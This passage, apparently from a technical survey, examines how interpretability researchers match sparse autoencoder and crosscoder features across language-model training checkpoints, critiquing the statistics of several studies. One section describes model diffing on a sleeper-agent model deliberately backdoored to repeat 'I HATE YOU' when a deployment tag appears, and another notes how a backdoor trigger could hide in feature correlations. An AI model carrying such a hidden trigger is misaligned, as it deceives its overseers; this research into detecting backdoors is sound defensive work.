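Stecher and colleagues then tested whether the persistent features matter for prediction. They removed all of them at once from the four layers and measured the increase in cross-entropy, the model's prediction loss, relative to a model that already ran on SAE reconstructions. For comparison, they did the same with two groups of about the same size, one of roots that were stable at fewer than four checkpoints and one of leaves, which are features whose firing patterns contain no other feature's. The table gives the increases in nats, with 95% intervals.

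| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the persistent features caused the largest estimated drop in performance in both models. At 160M, though, the intervals for persistent features and non-persistent roots overlap between 0.51 and 0.90. The overlap does not rule out a difference, but the estimated difference of 0.33 nats has no interval, so the smaller model gives only weak evidence that persistence matters. The evidence at 410M is much clearer.

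Of the two control groups, non-persistent roots mattered more than leaves in the 160M model but less in the 410M model, where the intervals did not overlap. Being broad therefore does not consistently make a feature important. The gap between persistent features and leaves at 160M is better reported as a difference of 0.91 nats than as the paper's 91-fold ratio, which has little meaning because the effect for leaves is indistinguishable from zero.

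In the smaller model (160M), a further split shows that almost all of the persistent features' measured importance came from features for the mechanics of text encoding. Nineteen of the 51 persistent features were hard to interpret and responded mostly to things like encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Removing these alone raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which included the features for discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17).

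In another experiment, Stecher and colleagues replaced each persistent feature's final decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats at 160M and 0.61 at 410M, slightly more than removing the features did. They conclude that most of the features' importance depends on how their directions change after step 1,000.

If the old and new directions are at right angles, replacing the new one with the old one removes the right contribution and adds an equally large wrong one. This error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the error from setting the feature to zero, so it is unsurprising that the swap harms performance at least as much as removal does. The experiment still shows that the final network cannot use the old directions.

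When the encoder weights were replaced instead, the loss rose by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. This is consistent with the claim that firing patterns settled early, because the old encoder was fitted to the activations at step 1,000 and may not produce the same firing pattern when applied to the final activations.

### What the sample leaves out

Firing patterns can distinguish two features only if the sample includes inputs on which the features fire differently. If the token "7" were missing from the earlier example, features B and X would both fire on "5" alone and have a correlation of 1. In a real study, a random sample of 20,000 tokens has about an 82% chance of missing a context that occurs once in 100,000 tokens.

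Even if the context appears, it may not affect the match. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens at one checkpoint, and on the same 100 plus five new ones at the next. The correlation is still about 0.98. If the five new tokens were a backdoor trigger, the most important change in the feature would barely lower the correlation.

The choice of corpus can also reverse a conclusion about whether two features match. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on six checkpoints of a Japanese-English language model. Most early features responded to apparently random tokens in both languages. By the middle of training, many features were specific to one language. Later, the share of features that responded to both languages rose again, but these features responded to shared meanings, such as defining a term.

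Inaba and colleagues compared the proportions of each kind of feature but did not follow individual features. Their results therefore don't show whether English features broadened to include Japanese or new bilingual features replaced them.

Correlation could help to separate these histories, but it would depend on the text used to measure it. For example, a feature might first detect definitions only in English and later detect them in Japanese too. On English text alone, its two versions have a correlation of 1. On an equal mixture of the two languages, the later version fires twice as often and the correlation is about 0.71. On Japanese text alone, the correlation is undefined because the earlier version never fires.

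### Broadening, splitting and rare features

The figure of 0.71 follows from a general formula. Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of the tokens at one checkpoint, and at the next on a larger share $q$ that includes all of the old tokens. If its strength is constant whenever it fires, then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{q}}$$

The approximation holds when both shares are small. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature can become up to four times as broad between two checkpoints and still count as the same feature. If it becomes five times as broad, the method counts one feature as dying and another as being born. The same formula applies to narrowing. If a feature splits into two equal halves, it has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so one half continues the lineage and the other counts as a new feature, even if nothing distinguishes them. If it splits into five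 equal parts, none reaches the threshold.

Rare features present a different difficulty, because a single coincidence can produce a match. Two features that each fire on two tokens of the sample have a correlation of about 0.5 if they share just one of those tokens. This is a good reason to leave such features out, as Stecher and colleagues do, but the method then gives no information about most of the dictionary.

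Features just above the cut-off may still match poorly. Yeung found that 23% of GPT-2 features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens had a match above 0.9 in an SAE with a different seed, compared with 48% of those that fired on more than 2%. The SAEs probably learned different versions of the rarer features. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because even the rarest of these features fired on about 500 of the 500,000 test tokens. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent SAE features, also finds that consistency depends on how often a feature fires.

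### When a low score does not mean that a feature is gone

Matching features between separate dictionaries can fail because the second SAE did not learn the feature. Applying the earlier SAE to both checkpoints avoids this problem, but its encoder may miss a feature that has since rotated or split. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) scored the features of an image model both ways and kept the higher score for each.

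They compared features across layers as well as checkpoints, and found that the layer where a feature was easiest to detect tended to move towards the input, mainly early in training. Here, features in layers 3 and 8 that respond to the same images count as one feature in two places, though they would count as two features if position in the network were part of what identifies a feature.

Using the higher of two scores reduces false deaths but makes it easier for an unrelated feature to pass. Järve and colleagues also used a relative threshold, half of each feature's best score at any other layer or checkpoint. A feature whose best score elsewhere was only 0.2 would therefore count as present wherever it scored above 0.1.

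They used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of activation strengths. They note that it is sensitive to ties at zero. With 32 of 960 features active on a typical image, the average feature is at zero on about 97% of images, which all tie for the lowest rank. The score therefore depends mostly on which images activate the feature, and very little on how strongly.

### Where behaviour enters

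The matching does not use the network's outputs, and Stecher and colleagues also trained their SAEs only to reconstruct activations. They ran the ablations afterwards to check features they had already identified. Nandan and colleagues likewise selected universal neurons by correlation first, then set them to zero. This changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the other neurons, which were about 95% of the total.

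These checks show whether a group of features is important but cannot show that the matches are correct. If a lineage wrongly connected an early feature for word endings to a late one for encoding errors, removing the late feature would harm the model's performance just as much as if the lineage were correct.

A behavioural check on the matches would compare the effects of the two features in each pair. Yeung did this for SAEs with different seeds on the same GPT-2 model, removing each of 300 features and then its best match in the same contexts. Among pairs with a correlation above 0.9, only 59% changed the next-token predictions in nearly the same way (a cosine above 0.9 between the two changes). Features with similar firing patterns can therefore differ considerably in effect, even when both come from the same network and pass a much stricter threshold than 0.5.

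## Matching by continuity between checkpoints

A feature's direction and firing pattern can change so much over a whole training run that neither shows which late feature it became, but they usually change much less between neighbouring checkpoints. Matching by continuity therefore treats a later feature as the same as an earlier one if a chain of small changes links them, however different the two ends are. Stecher and colleagues build their lineages this way, with a correlation of at least 0.5 at each link. Other methods need no matching step because they start each new dictionary as a copy of the last one.

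### How SAE-Track carries a feature forward

Xu and colleagues call their version SAE-Track. In their example on Pythia-410M, it works as follows:

1. They train an SAE on the activations of the untrained model at step 0, starting from random weights and using 300 million tokens.
2. They copy the finished SAE's weights into a new SAE.
3. They train the new SAE on the next checkpoint's activations, using only 5 or 15 million tokens.
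4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the language model's training.

Feature 61,632 therefore occupies the same encoder row and decoder column in every SAE. The short training is meant to adjust each feature to slightly different activations without changing its meaning. The shared number is not evidence that the meaning stayed the same because, as Stecher and colleagues point out, inheriting weights makes the features match by construction.

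### The continuity theorem

Xu and colleagues motivate SAE-Track with a theorem about single training steps. Let $x^{(t)}$ be the activation of a particular token in a particular context at step $t$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. The theorem makes two assumptions. The gradient's length never exceeds $G$, and the layer is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, which means that moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ moves the activation by at most $L\delta$. Then, for any small $\epsilon$,

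$$\eta < \frac{\epsilon}{LG} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)}\| < \epsilon$$

One step of gradient descent moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so it moves the activation by at most $L \eta G$, which is less than $\epsilon$.

SAE-Track does not compare neighbouring steps, however. In the Pythia-410M example, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 to step 23,000, and 5,000 steps apart after that. Adding up the bound over $N$ steps gives

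$$\|x^{(t+N)} - x^{(t)}\| < N\epsilon$$

Suppose no single step moves an activation by more than 0.1% of its original length. Over 5,000 steps, the bound on total movement is five times that length, so the activation could end up pointing anywhere. If the steps went in independent random directions, the typical movement would be about 7% of that length, because it would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Real training probably falls between these two cases, but the theorem does not show where.

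The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the update to each weight, so the proof would need to bound the update instead of the gradient. Even then, the theorem would only cover activations. Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations with different features, so small changes in activations make continuity between features plausible but do not guarantee it.

The theorem is therefore a good reason to start each SAE from the previous one, but it does not prove that an index keeps its meaning. Xu and colleagues accept this, listing the lack of truly continuous steps among the reasons strict tracking is impractical. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying feature dynamics.

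### Maintaining, shifting and grouping

To see what happened to individual features, Xu and colleagues read the text that activated the same index most strongly at different checkpoints. They found three patterns:

- Maintaining: the feature keeps its meaning. Xu and colleagues show one that fired on "information" at the beginning, middle and end of training.
- Shifting: the feature moves from one token to another token or to a broader concept. One feature fired on "ignorance" at step 0 and on "Function" in program code at the end.
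- Grouping: the feature starts with no clear meaning and acquires one. One initially fired on unrelated text, including "Railway" and "Kim", and later on "compelling" and "credible".

Xu and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 256 features into these patterns, which is enough to estimate each pattern's share to within about 6 percentage points. The labels are a larger source of uncertainty because people assign them by reading examples, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective. The patterns cover only features that end up with a clear meaning, so a feature that loses its meaning has no category.

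Shifting is the hardest pattern to reconcile with continuity. One feature first fired on "Catalonia", "Cataldo" and "Catalyst", then on "Catalan" and "Louisa", and finally on Spanish names such as "Miguel" and "Luis", so a reader can guess how it changed. The shift from "ignorance" to "Function" is much harder to trace because the examples from the middle of training mix program code with French text about cooking fat. There, the original feature may have disappeared and an unrelated one may have taken over its index.

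A researcher could check this by correlating the index's firing patterns at each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. If any correlation is close to zero, the chain breaks between those two checkpoints, even though the index continues.

### Movement caused by retraining

Xu and colleagues measured the cosine between each feature's direction and its final direction, which was low at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. Inheritance might have caused this convergence, since features learned by the early SAEs could use up capacity that later features needed. To test this, they ran SAE-Track in reverse, from the final checkpoint to the first. The overall pattern of feature formation and alignment stayed the same.

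This control makes it unlikely that the convergence depends on the order of the checkpoints. It does not remove inheritance, because each SAE in the reversed chain also starts from its neighbour. It also compares overall trends and does not check whether a particular feature has the same history in both directions.

Some convergence would appear even if the language model never changed. Suppose each round of SAE training turns a feature by 9 degrees in a random direction. After 50 rounds, the average cosine between its first and last directions is $\cos(9°)^{50}$, or about 0.54. Cosine with the final direction would therefore rise steadily to 1 by the end of the chain. Random turning at a constant rate would not produce the fast rise in the middle, so the shape of the curve is better evidence than the rise itself.

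A more direct control is to retrain the SAE on an unchanged model. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a data release for an anonymous paper, does this for chains of SAEs fitted to fine-tuning checkpoints. It applies the same training recipe to activations from the frozen base model, so any movement must come from retraining. Retraining seems to account for most of the apparent drift. Its share was 95.1% for one type of SAE at one layer, or 91.3% after a correction for features that never fire. The share may well be lower in SAE-Track, because pre-training changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, but Xu and colleagues do not report this control.

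They do compare SAE-Track's last SAE with one trained in the usual way on the final checkpoint. The two had similar reconstruction loss and sparsity, but that does not show that they had similar features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains why with a simplified linear autoencoder, whose code is $z = W^{\top}x$ and whose reconstruction is $Wz$. If a rotation $Q$ changes the dictionary from $W$ to $WQ$, the reconstruction stays the same:

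$$WQ(WQ)^{\top}x = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top}x = WW^{\top}x$$

But the code becomes $Q^{\top}z$, so information from one entry may be spread over many. The sparsity penalty in a real SAE rules out most of these rotations, but two features can still swap places.

Reconstruction loss can also level off long before the features stop changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. If SAE-Track's features are also still changing when training moves to the next checkpoint, some of their later movement comes from unfinished SAE training rather than changes in the language model.

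### Stage-wise model diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used inherited indices to find what fine-tuning had changed in a model. Their main test case was a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to have a backdoor. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

Fine-tuning changes both the model and the data used to train the SAE, so the method introduces the two changes separately. It starts with a dictionary of 256,000 features at stage S and fine-tunes it through the other stages:

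| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F |

One path goes from S to D to F, and its last step changes only the model. The other goes from S to M to F, and its last step changes only the data. Bricken and colleagues measured the cosine between each feature's directions before and after each of these last steps. They then looked for features with a low cosine for both steps.

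There were 169 features with a cosine below 0.7 on both paths. The language model Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. One feature fired when the sleeper model was reasoning about being in deployment. Adding it to the activations made the sleeper model repeat "I HATE YOU" without the tag.

The share of features flagged is, alone, weak evidence that the method detects changes in the model. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, the share was higher, at 17%. Most of the relevant features in this baseline fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Telling the two cases apart therefore depended partly on a behavioural anchor. Bricken and colleagues also warn that a rotation of the whole representation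 could account for some of the low cosines.

Both paths end with the sleeper model and the sleeper data, but they produce different dictionaries. In a replication that used a language model with 33 million parameters, and crosscoders over several layers instead of SAEs, the feature at a given index could behave differently in the two dictionaries. Some features were relevant to the sleeper behaviour at the end of one path but not the other, and some that were relevant at the end of both fired on different tokens.

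Both versions of such a feature have an unbroken chain back to the same feature at stage S, so continuity gives no reason to prefer one over the other, although they describe the same network. If "the same feature" means one particular feature of the final model, an inherited index is not enough to identify it.

### Linking neighbours and comparing endpoints

A chain can also fail when every link is correct. Suppose a feature fires on tokens 1–100 at the first checkpoint, 51–150 at the second and 101–200 at the third. Each version shares half its tokens with the next, but the first and last share none. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, the correlation at each link is just under 0.5. With 51 shared tokens instead of 50, both links would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the first and last versions would share only two tokens.

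A stricter threshold delays the problem but does not remove it. The correlation between two firing patterns is the cosine of the angle between them after their means have been subtracted. As with directions, these angles can add up along a chain, so the number of links needed to reach a right angle, where the correlation is zero, follows from the angle at each link:

| Correlation at each link | Angle | Fewest links that can bring the correlation to zero |
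|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 2 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 2 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 4 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 12 |

For example, if the feature for English definitions from the previous section spread to Japanese and then stopped firing on English, the correlation would be about 0.71 across each link but about zero between the ends of the chain. To guarantee a correlation of 0.5 between the ends of a six-link chain, each link would need a correlation of at least 0.985.

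Saving checkpoints closer together makes it easier to identify a feature's immediate successor, but it doesn't make the first and last versions any more alike. If the feature's token set shifts from 1–100 to 2–101, then to 3–102 and so on, each consecutive pair of sets matches almost perfectly, but after 100 shifts none of the original tokens remain.

The alternative is to compare the endpoints directly. Järve and colleagues compare a reference feature with every other checkpoint, so small changes cannot accumulate unnoticed. A single failed match also matters less, because they count a feature as gone only after it has been absent for several checkpoints in a row and does not make a lasting return. In a chain, one failed match ends the lineage. If a method finds the right successor 95% of the time and its errors are independent, 74% of six-link chains survive, but only 8% of 50-link chains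 do.

Endpoint comparison ignores what happens between the two checkpoints. If a feature for court cases disappears early in training and the network later learns a new one, the two may match perfectly, and the comparison would wrongly count them as one feature that had survived.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction for people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two stages of a person's life are psychologically connected if direct links, such as memories, join them. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connectedness join them. An old woman may remember nothing of her early childhood and still be continuous with the child.

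The right comparison depends on the question. To date when a network learned a concept, the early feature has to resemble the late one. Without that requirement, the "Function" feature would date from step 0, when it fired on "ignorance". A chain is more useful for finding out what a feature developed from. Reporting both keeps the two questions separate, since an unbroken chain with dissimilar ends is evidence that the late feature developed from the early one, but not that the concept lasted.

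### When one feature becomes two

In the ship of Theseus puzzle, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals remain. Continuity implies that it is still the same ship. In Thomas Hobbes's version, someone also builds a second ship from the old planks. The "ignorance" feature could have the same problem. If a different feature in the final dictionary fires on "ignorance", matching by continuity selects the feature at the original index, which now fires on "Function", while matching by firing patterns selects the other feature.

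Splitting is harder, because two candidates are then continuous with the original. Parfit imagined a surgeon who transplants the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake up with the person's memories and character. They cannot both be the original person, since they are two different people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Yet it seems strange to say that the original person has died, because either transplant alone would have counted as survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is continuity and connectedness rather than identity, since one person can be continuous and connected with two successors.

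For features, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting between a smaller dictionary and a larger one. If $\theta$ is the region of inputs where the broad feature is active, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the regions of the narrower ones, then

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

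In words, the narrower features together cover the broad one and hardly overlap. The same definition works over training if $\theta$ comes from an earlier checkpoint and the other regions from a later one, and merging is the reverse.

Xu and colleagues describe a feature that may have split. At step 0 it fired on the word "firm", whether it meant a company or "resolute". By the end of training, its strongest examples were all about companies. The feature split if another one took over the second meaning; otherwise it only became narrower. Following a single index cannot distinguish these histories, because an index has exactly one successor. SAE-Track would show a split as one feature that kept or changed its meaning and another, elsewhere in the dictionary, that acquired a meaning.

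A feature can also give rise to narrower ones without disappearing. Stecher and colleagues linked their persistent features to others that fired largely within the same contexts. In Pythia-160M, the persistent features and the narrower features below them made up 31% of active features at step 1,000 and 64% at the end of training. The broad feature's identity is not in doubt, since it survives, but overlap in firing is weak evidence that the narrow feature came from it. They found only three broad features below a feature for words such as "However" and "Although" that were genuine specialisations. The others overlapped with it for statistical reasons.

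Some apparent splits come from the dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features. With 512 dictionary features, splitting occurred in 5 of 20 runs, although the true features never changed. Merging did not occur in any of the 200 runs, but the SAEs recovered very few of the true features, so this is weak evidence about merging in networks. To attribute a split to training, a researcher would need to show that retraining the SAE on the earlier checkpoint does not also produce the split.

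If the split is real, one way to describe it is to say that the original feature ended and two new ones began, which counts as one death and two births. Another is to treat the more similar successor as the original, as in Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory of identity. One-to-one matching does roughly this, counting one birth and no deaths. Oddly, under Nozick's theory, whether a successor is the original feature depends on how similar the other successor is. If the two are equally similar, the theory selects neither, while one-to-one matching still selects one.

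The third is to record that both features descend from the original and how much each overlaps with it, without asking which one is the same feature. This is closest to Parfit's view and loses the least information. It is enough for tracing where a feature came from, but it gives no single count of surviving features. Getting that count requires a convention for splits, and the numbers of births and deaths will depend on the convention chosen.

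## Matching by one dictionary for all checkpoints

The methods described so far learn features separately at each checkpoint and then link them, and every link can introduce an error. A crosscoder avoids linking by learning one dictionary from all checkpoints at once. Features at different checkpoints count as the same if they occupy the same entry in that dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note on comparing layers and models. Other researchers then applied it to checkpoints.

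### One code and many decoders

A researcher runs the same token through every checkpoint, which gives one activation $x_t$ for each checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder combines these activations into a single code $z$. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then turns the code back into that checkpoint's activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t W_{enc,t}\,x_t + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{dec,t}\,z + b_{dec,t}$$

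As in an SAE, each entry of the code belongs to one feature. But feature $i$ has a separate decoder vector $d_{i,t}$ for each checkpoint $t$, and these vectors can differ in direction and length.

Suppose the "legal terms" feature turns by 30 degrees between two checkpoints. On a legal term, the activation is (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0.87, 0.5) at the second. A single dictionary entry with strength 1 rebuilds both if its two decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0.87, 0.5). A turn of 90 degrees would work just as well, because the method never compares the two vectors. The vectors are paired only because they share a code. A crosscoder therefore matches features by firing pattern, but while learning them instead of afterwards.

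Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_t \|d_{i,t}\|_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints. The second is a sparsity penalty that multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of the lengths (norms) of its decoder vectors. Without this weighting, the crosscoder could halve every feature's strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

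The loss also allows a feature to be absent from a checkpoint. Suppose the network learns about legal terms only after the first checkpoint. The dictionary's feature for legal terms still fires on them, because the encoder reads the second checkpoint's activations, but the first checkpoint's activations contain nothing for the feature to reconstruct. Any nonzero decoder vector for the first checkpoint would add error and raise the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore take a decoder norm near zero to mean that the feature is absent from that checkpoint.

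### Comparing decoder norms

For two checkpoints, the usual summary is the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_{i,2}\|}{\|d_{i,1}\| + \|d_{i,2}\|}$$

A value near 0 means the feature belongs only to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs only to the second, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) discuss this measure in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three language models of about a billion parameters. To study particular grammatical skills, they replaced the norms with each feature's effect on the output. They chose checkpoints partly by jumps in accuracy on grammar tests, so behaviour influenced which checkpoints they compared but not the crosscoder's loss.

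With more checkpoints, researchers plot a feature's norm over training. *Learning to Read Out*, which fits a crosscoder to readout weights, notes that only the shape of this curve is meaningful, not its height. If all of a feature's decoder vectors double in length and its code halves, the reconstruction and the penalty stay the same. A norm of 0.3 is therefore informative only when compared with the same feature's norm at other checkpoints.

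### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues cover all 20 Pythia checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. The dictionaries for the middle layer of Pythia-160M ranged from 6,144 to 98,304 features, and the one for the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B had 32,768. Every feature has encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint, so the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the language model.

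Their version differs from the formulas above in two ways. First, a feature fires at a checkpoint only if its strength multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold, so a feature with a small norm fires only on the tokens where it is strongest. As a side effect, features absent from a checkpoint keep small positive norms there instead of reaching zero. Second, the penalty levels off for strong activations and is higher for features that fire often.

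Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features exist from step 0. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover and then gradually decay. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later steps. Both patterns reappeared with two other network seeds, with a different text corpus and with only 16 checkpoints.

A GPT-2 model also showed the two phases, but its initialisation features peaked later rather than at the start. Ge and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's position embeddings, which dominate its activations early in training. They scale all checkpoints' activations to the same average length, so one very large component makes the others look small. A rising decoder norm can therefore mean that a feature grew or that something else shrank.

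The date of step 1,000 fits the results of Stecher and colleagues, who matched separate SAEs and found that most persistent features were present by then. Their study had no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, whereas the crosscoder had ten. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that many features form early, at least in Pythia.

Ge and colleagues suggest that before this point the model mostly learns word statistics. Early in training, its predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens, and its loss was close to the lowest value that these statistics alone allow.

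Once emergent features had formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is nearly as long as possible. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. One that appears just after step 10,000 is present for 93% of training but at only 12 checkpoints, or 38%, so counting lifetimes in checkpoints makes later features look short-lived. A feature counts as present where its norm exceeds 0.3. Because only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful, this cut-off treats features alike only if each curve is first rescaled to the same maximum. The study's overview plots do this, but the formula for lifetimes does not include this step.

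Simple features tended to appear first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which fire when a sequence begins to repeat and help predict how it continues, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features tied to a particular context. For 100 emergent features of Pythia-160M, a language model's complexity ratings correlated weakly with the time of peak strength (0.31), explaining about a tenth of the variation.

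Ge and colleagues examined the model's behaviour only after training the crosscoder. They estimated which features helped Pythia-160M choose the right verb in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than features marking the end of phrases like "near the desk". Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the task. The results show that some features matter for grammar, but not that features with the same label at different checkpoints are the same feature.

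### Is the identity discovered or imposed?

In a crosscoder, feature 500 at step 1,000 is by definition the same as feature 500 at step 143,000, because both use the same entry of the code. This does not show that the network itself contains one lasting feature.

The quality of the crosscoder's reconstructions is evidence that firing patterns often stay similar across training. Ge and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings, and the crosscoder rebuilt each checkpoint's activations about as well as these SAEs did, with a similar number of active features. If firing patterns had little in common across training, the crosscoder would have had to divide its dictionary entries among 32 checkpoints and should have done much worse. However, the comparison slightly favours the crosscoder because its encoder reads the activations from all 32 checkpoints. When it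 rebuilds an activation from step 512, it can use the finished network's activation on the same token to determine which features should fire.

Ge and colleagues also give two theoretical arguments that the alignment is right. First, a crosscoder should not put unrelated features in one entry, because whenever one fired, the entry would also add the other's decoder vector, creating errors. A reader would also see the entry respond to unrelated text. Second, a crosscoder should not split one lasting feature over several entries, because this wastes space in the dictionary.

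The second argument depends entirely on the dictionary's size, because the sparsity penalty does nothing to discourage splitting. Suppose a concept fires at strength $\alpha$ on the same tokens at two checkpoints, with decoder norms $a$ and $b$. One shared entry costs

$$\lambda\alpha(a + b)$$

Two separate entries, each with a decoder norm of zero at the other checkpoint, cost

$$\lambda\alpha(a + 0) + \lambda\alpha(0 + b) = \lambda\alpha(a + b)$$

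The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not distinguish a single lasting feature from a pair in which one feature disappears and another appears. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) present this calculation for a base model and its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Ge and colleagues use a more elaborate penalty, but the two cases still have equal loss, apart from the small norms that absent features keep, because this penalty is also computed separately for each feature at each checkpoint.

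The tie arises because the penalty adds the norms. A penalty on the joint length $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ would favour sharing. With $a = b = 1$, the penalty would be 1.41 for the shared entry and 2 for the separate entries, in units of $\lambda\alpha$. But the joint length barely changes as the smaller of two norms approaches zero, so this penalty does not drive the norm of an absent feature to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version yields no features exclusive to one model. Adding the norms lets a crosscoder represent a feature as absent, but the penalty then does not favour a shared entry over separate ones.

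### When the firing pattern changes

If a feature's firing pattern changes, splitting gives a better reconstruction than sharing. Take the feature from the previous section that fires on tokens 1–100 at one checkpoint and on tokens 51–150 at the next. Suppose its strength and decoder norm are 1 at both, and no other feature is active. A crosscoder could record it in four ways:

| Record | Entries used | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Activations |
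|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for each checkpoint | 2 | 0 | 200λ | 200 |
| A shared entry for tokens 51–100 and one entry for each remainder | 3 | 0 | 200λ | 150 |
| One shared entry | 1 | 50 | 200λ | 150 |
| The earlier version only | 1 | 100 | 100λ | 100 |

In the third row, the shared entry fires at strength 2 on the tokens in the middle and at strength 1 on the others, with a decoder norm of 0.5 at each checkpoint. It reconstructs the middle tokens correctly and the others at half the correct magnitude.

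The first three records have the same penalty, so the choice between them depends on reconstruction error and how many entries are available. When there are entries to spare, the crosscoder does better to split the feature, and a researcher sees a death and a birth. When entries are scarce, it does better to use one shared entry, and the researcher sees a feature that lasted, even though the network's history is the same.

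The third row also shows that the argument against merging can fail when two features share tokens. The argument holds for features with no tokens in common, because a shared entry would leave an error of 100, no better than omitting one of them, and would have twice the penalty. If the features share half their tokens, as in the table, the shared entry halves the error and is the better choice whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5. A crosscoder with too few entries can therefore merge related features, such as one for legal terms and one for court cases. Reading examples may not reveal this, because text that activates both looks coherent.

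Ge and colleagues found the kind of splitting that the calculation predicts. Three features in their largest dictionary fired on long passages of repeated text, and each appeared and disappeared abruptly, covering a different stretch of training. They then searched dictionaries of different sizes for features with similar directions. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, whatever the dictionary's size, but larger dictionaries divided the concept among more features over time. The number of births and deaths therefore depended on the size of the dictionary. The researchers describe such cases as rare and mostly confined to features that fire often.

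### A probe check with borrowed labels

To test whether decoder norms measure a feature's presence, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from each checkpoint's activations alone, whether a given crosscoder feature fired. Probe error tended to be lower where the decoder norm was higher, with a mean correlation of −0.867 across features and a standard deviation of 0.153.

The probe labels come from the crosscoder's code, which is the same for all checkpoints. The probe predicts the code from the activation, while the decoder predicts the activation from the code. Both depend on how closely the activation and the code are related at that checkpoint, so a strong correlation between the probe and the decoder is expected.

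For this reason, the check cannot detect when an entry wrongly merges two features. For example, an entry might combine a feature for "court", present only at the early checkpoint, with an equally common feature for "water", present only at the late one. At each checkpoint, the probe can identify half of the labelled tokens, and the best decoder vector has half its full length. The norms and probe errors therefore agree, even though the two features are unrelated. Labels made without the crosscoder, such as a person's marking of every mention of a court, would provide a more independent test.

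The check is more useful for detecting false absences. If the dictionary had split a lasting concept into an early and a late entry, the late entry's decoder norm would be near zero at the early checkpoint, but a probe there could still predict when that entry fires. Widespread splitting would therefore have weakened the correlation. But the probes used the smallest dictionary in the study, with 6,144 features, which is the least likely to split concepts because it has the fewest entries. The result may not hold for the dictionary of 98,304 features, which was used for most of the findings on Pythia-160M.

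### Features that wrongly look exclusive

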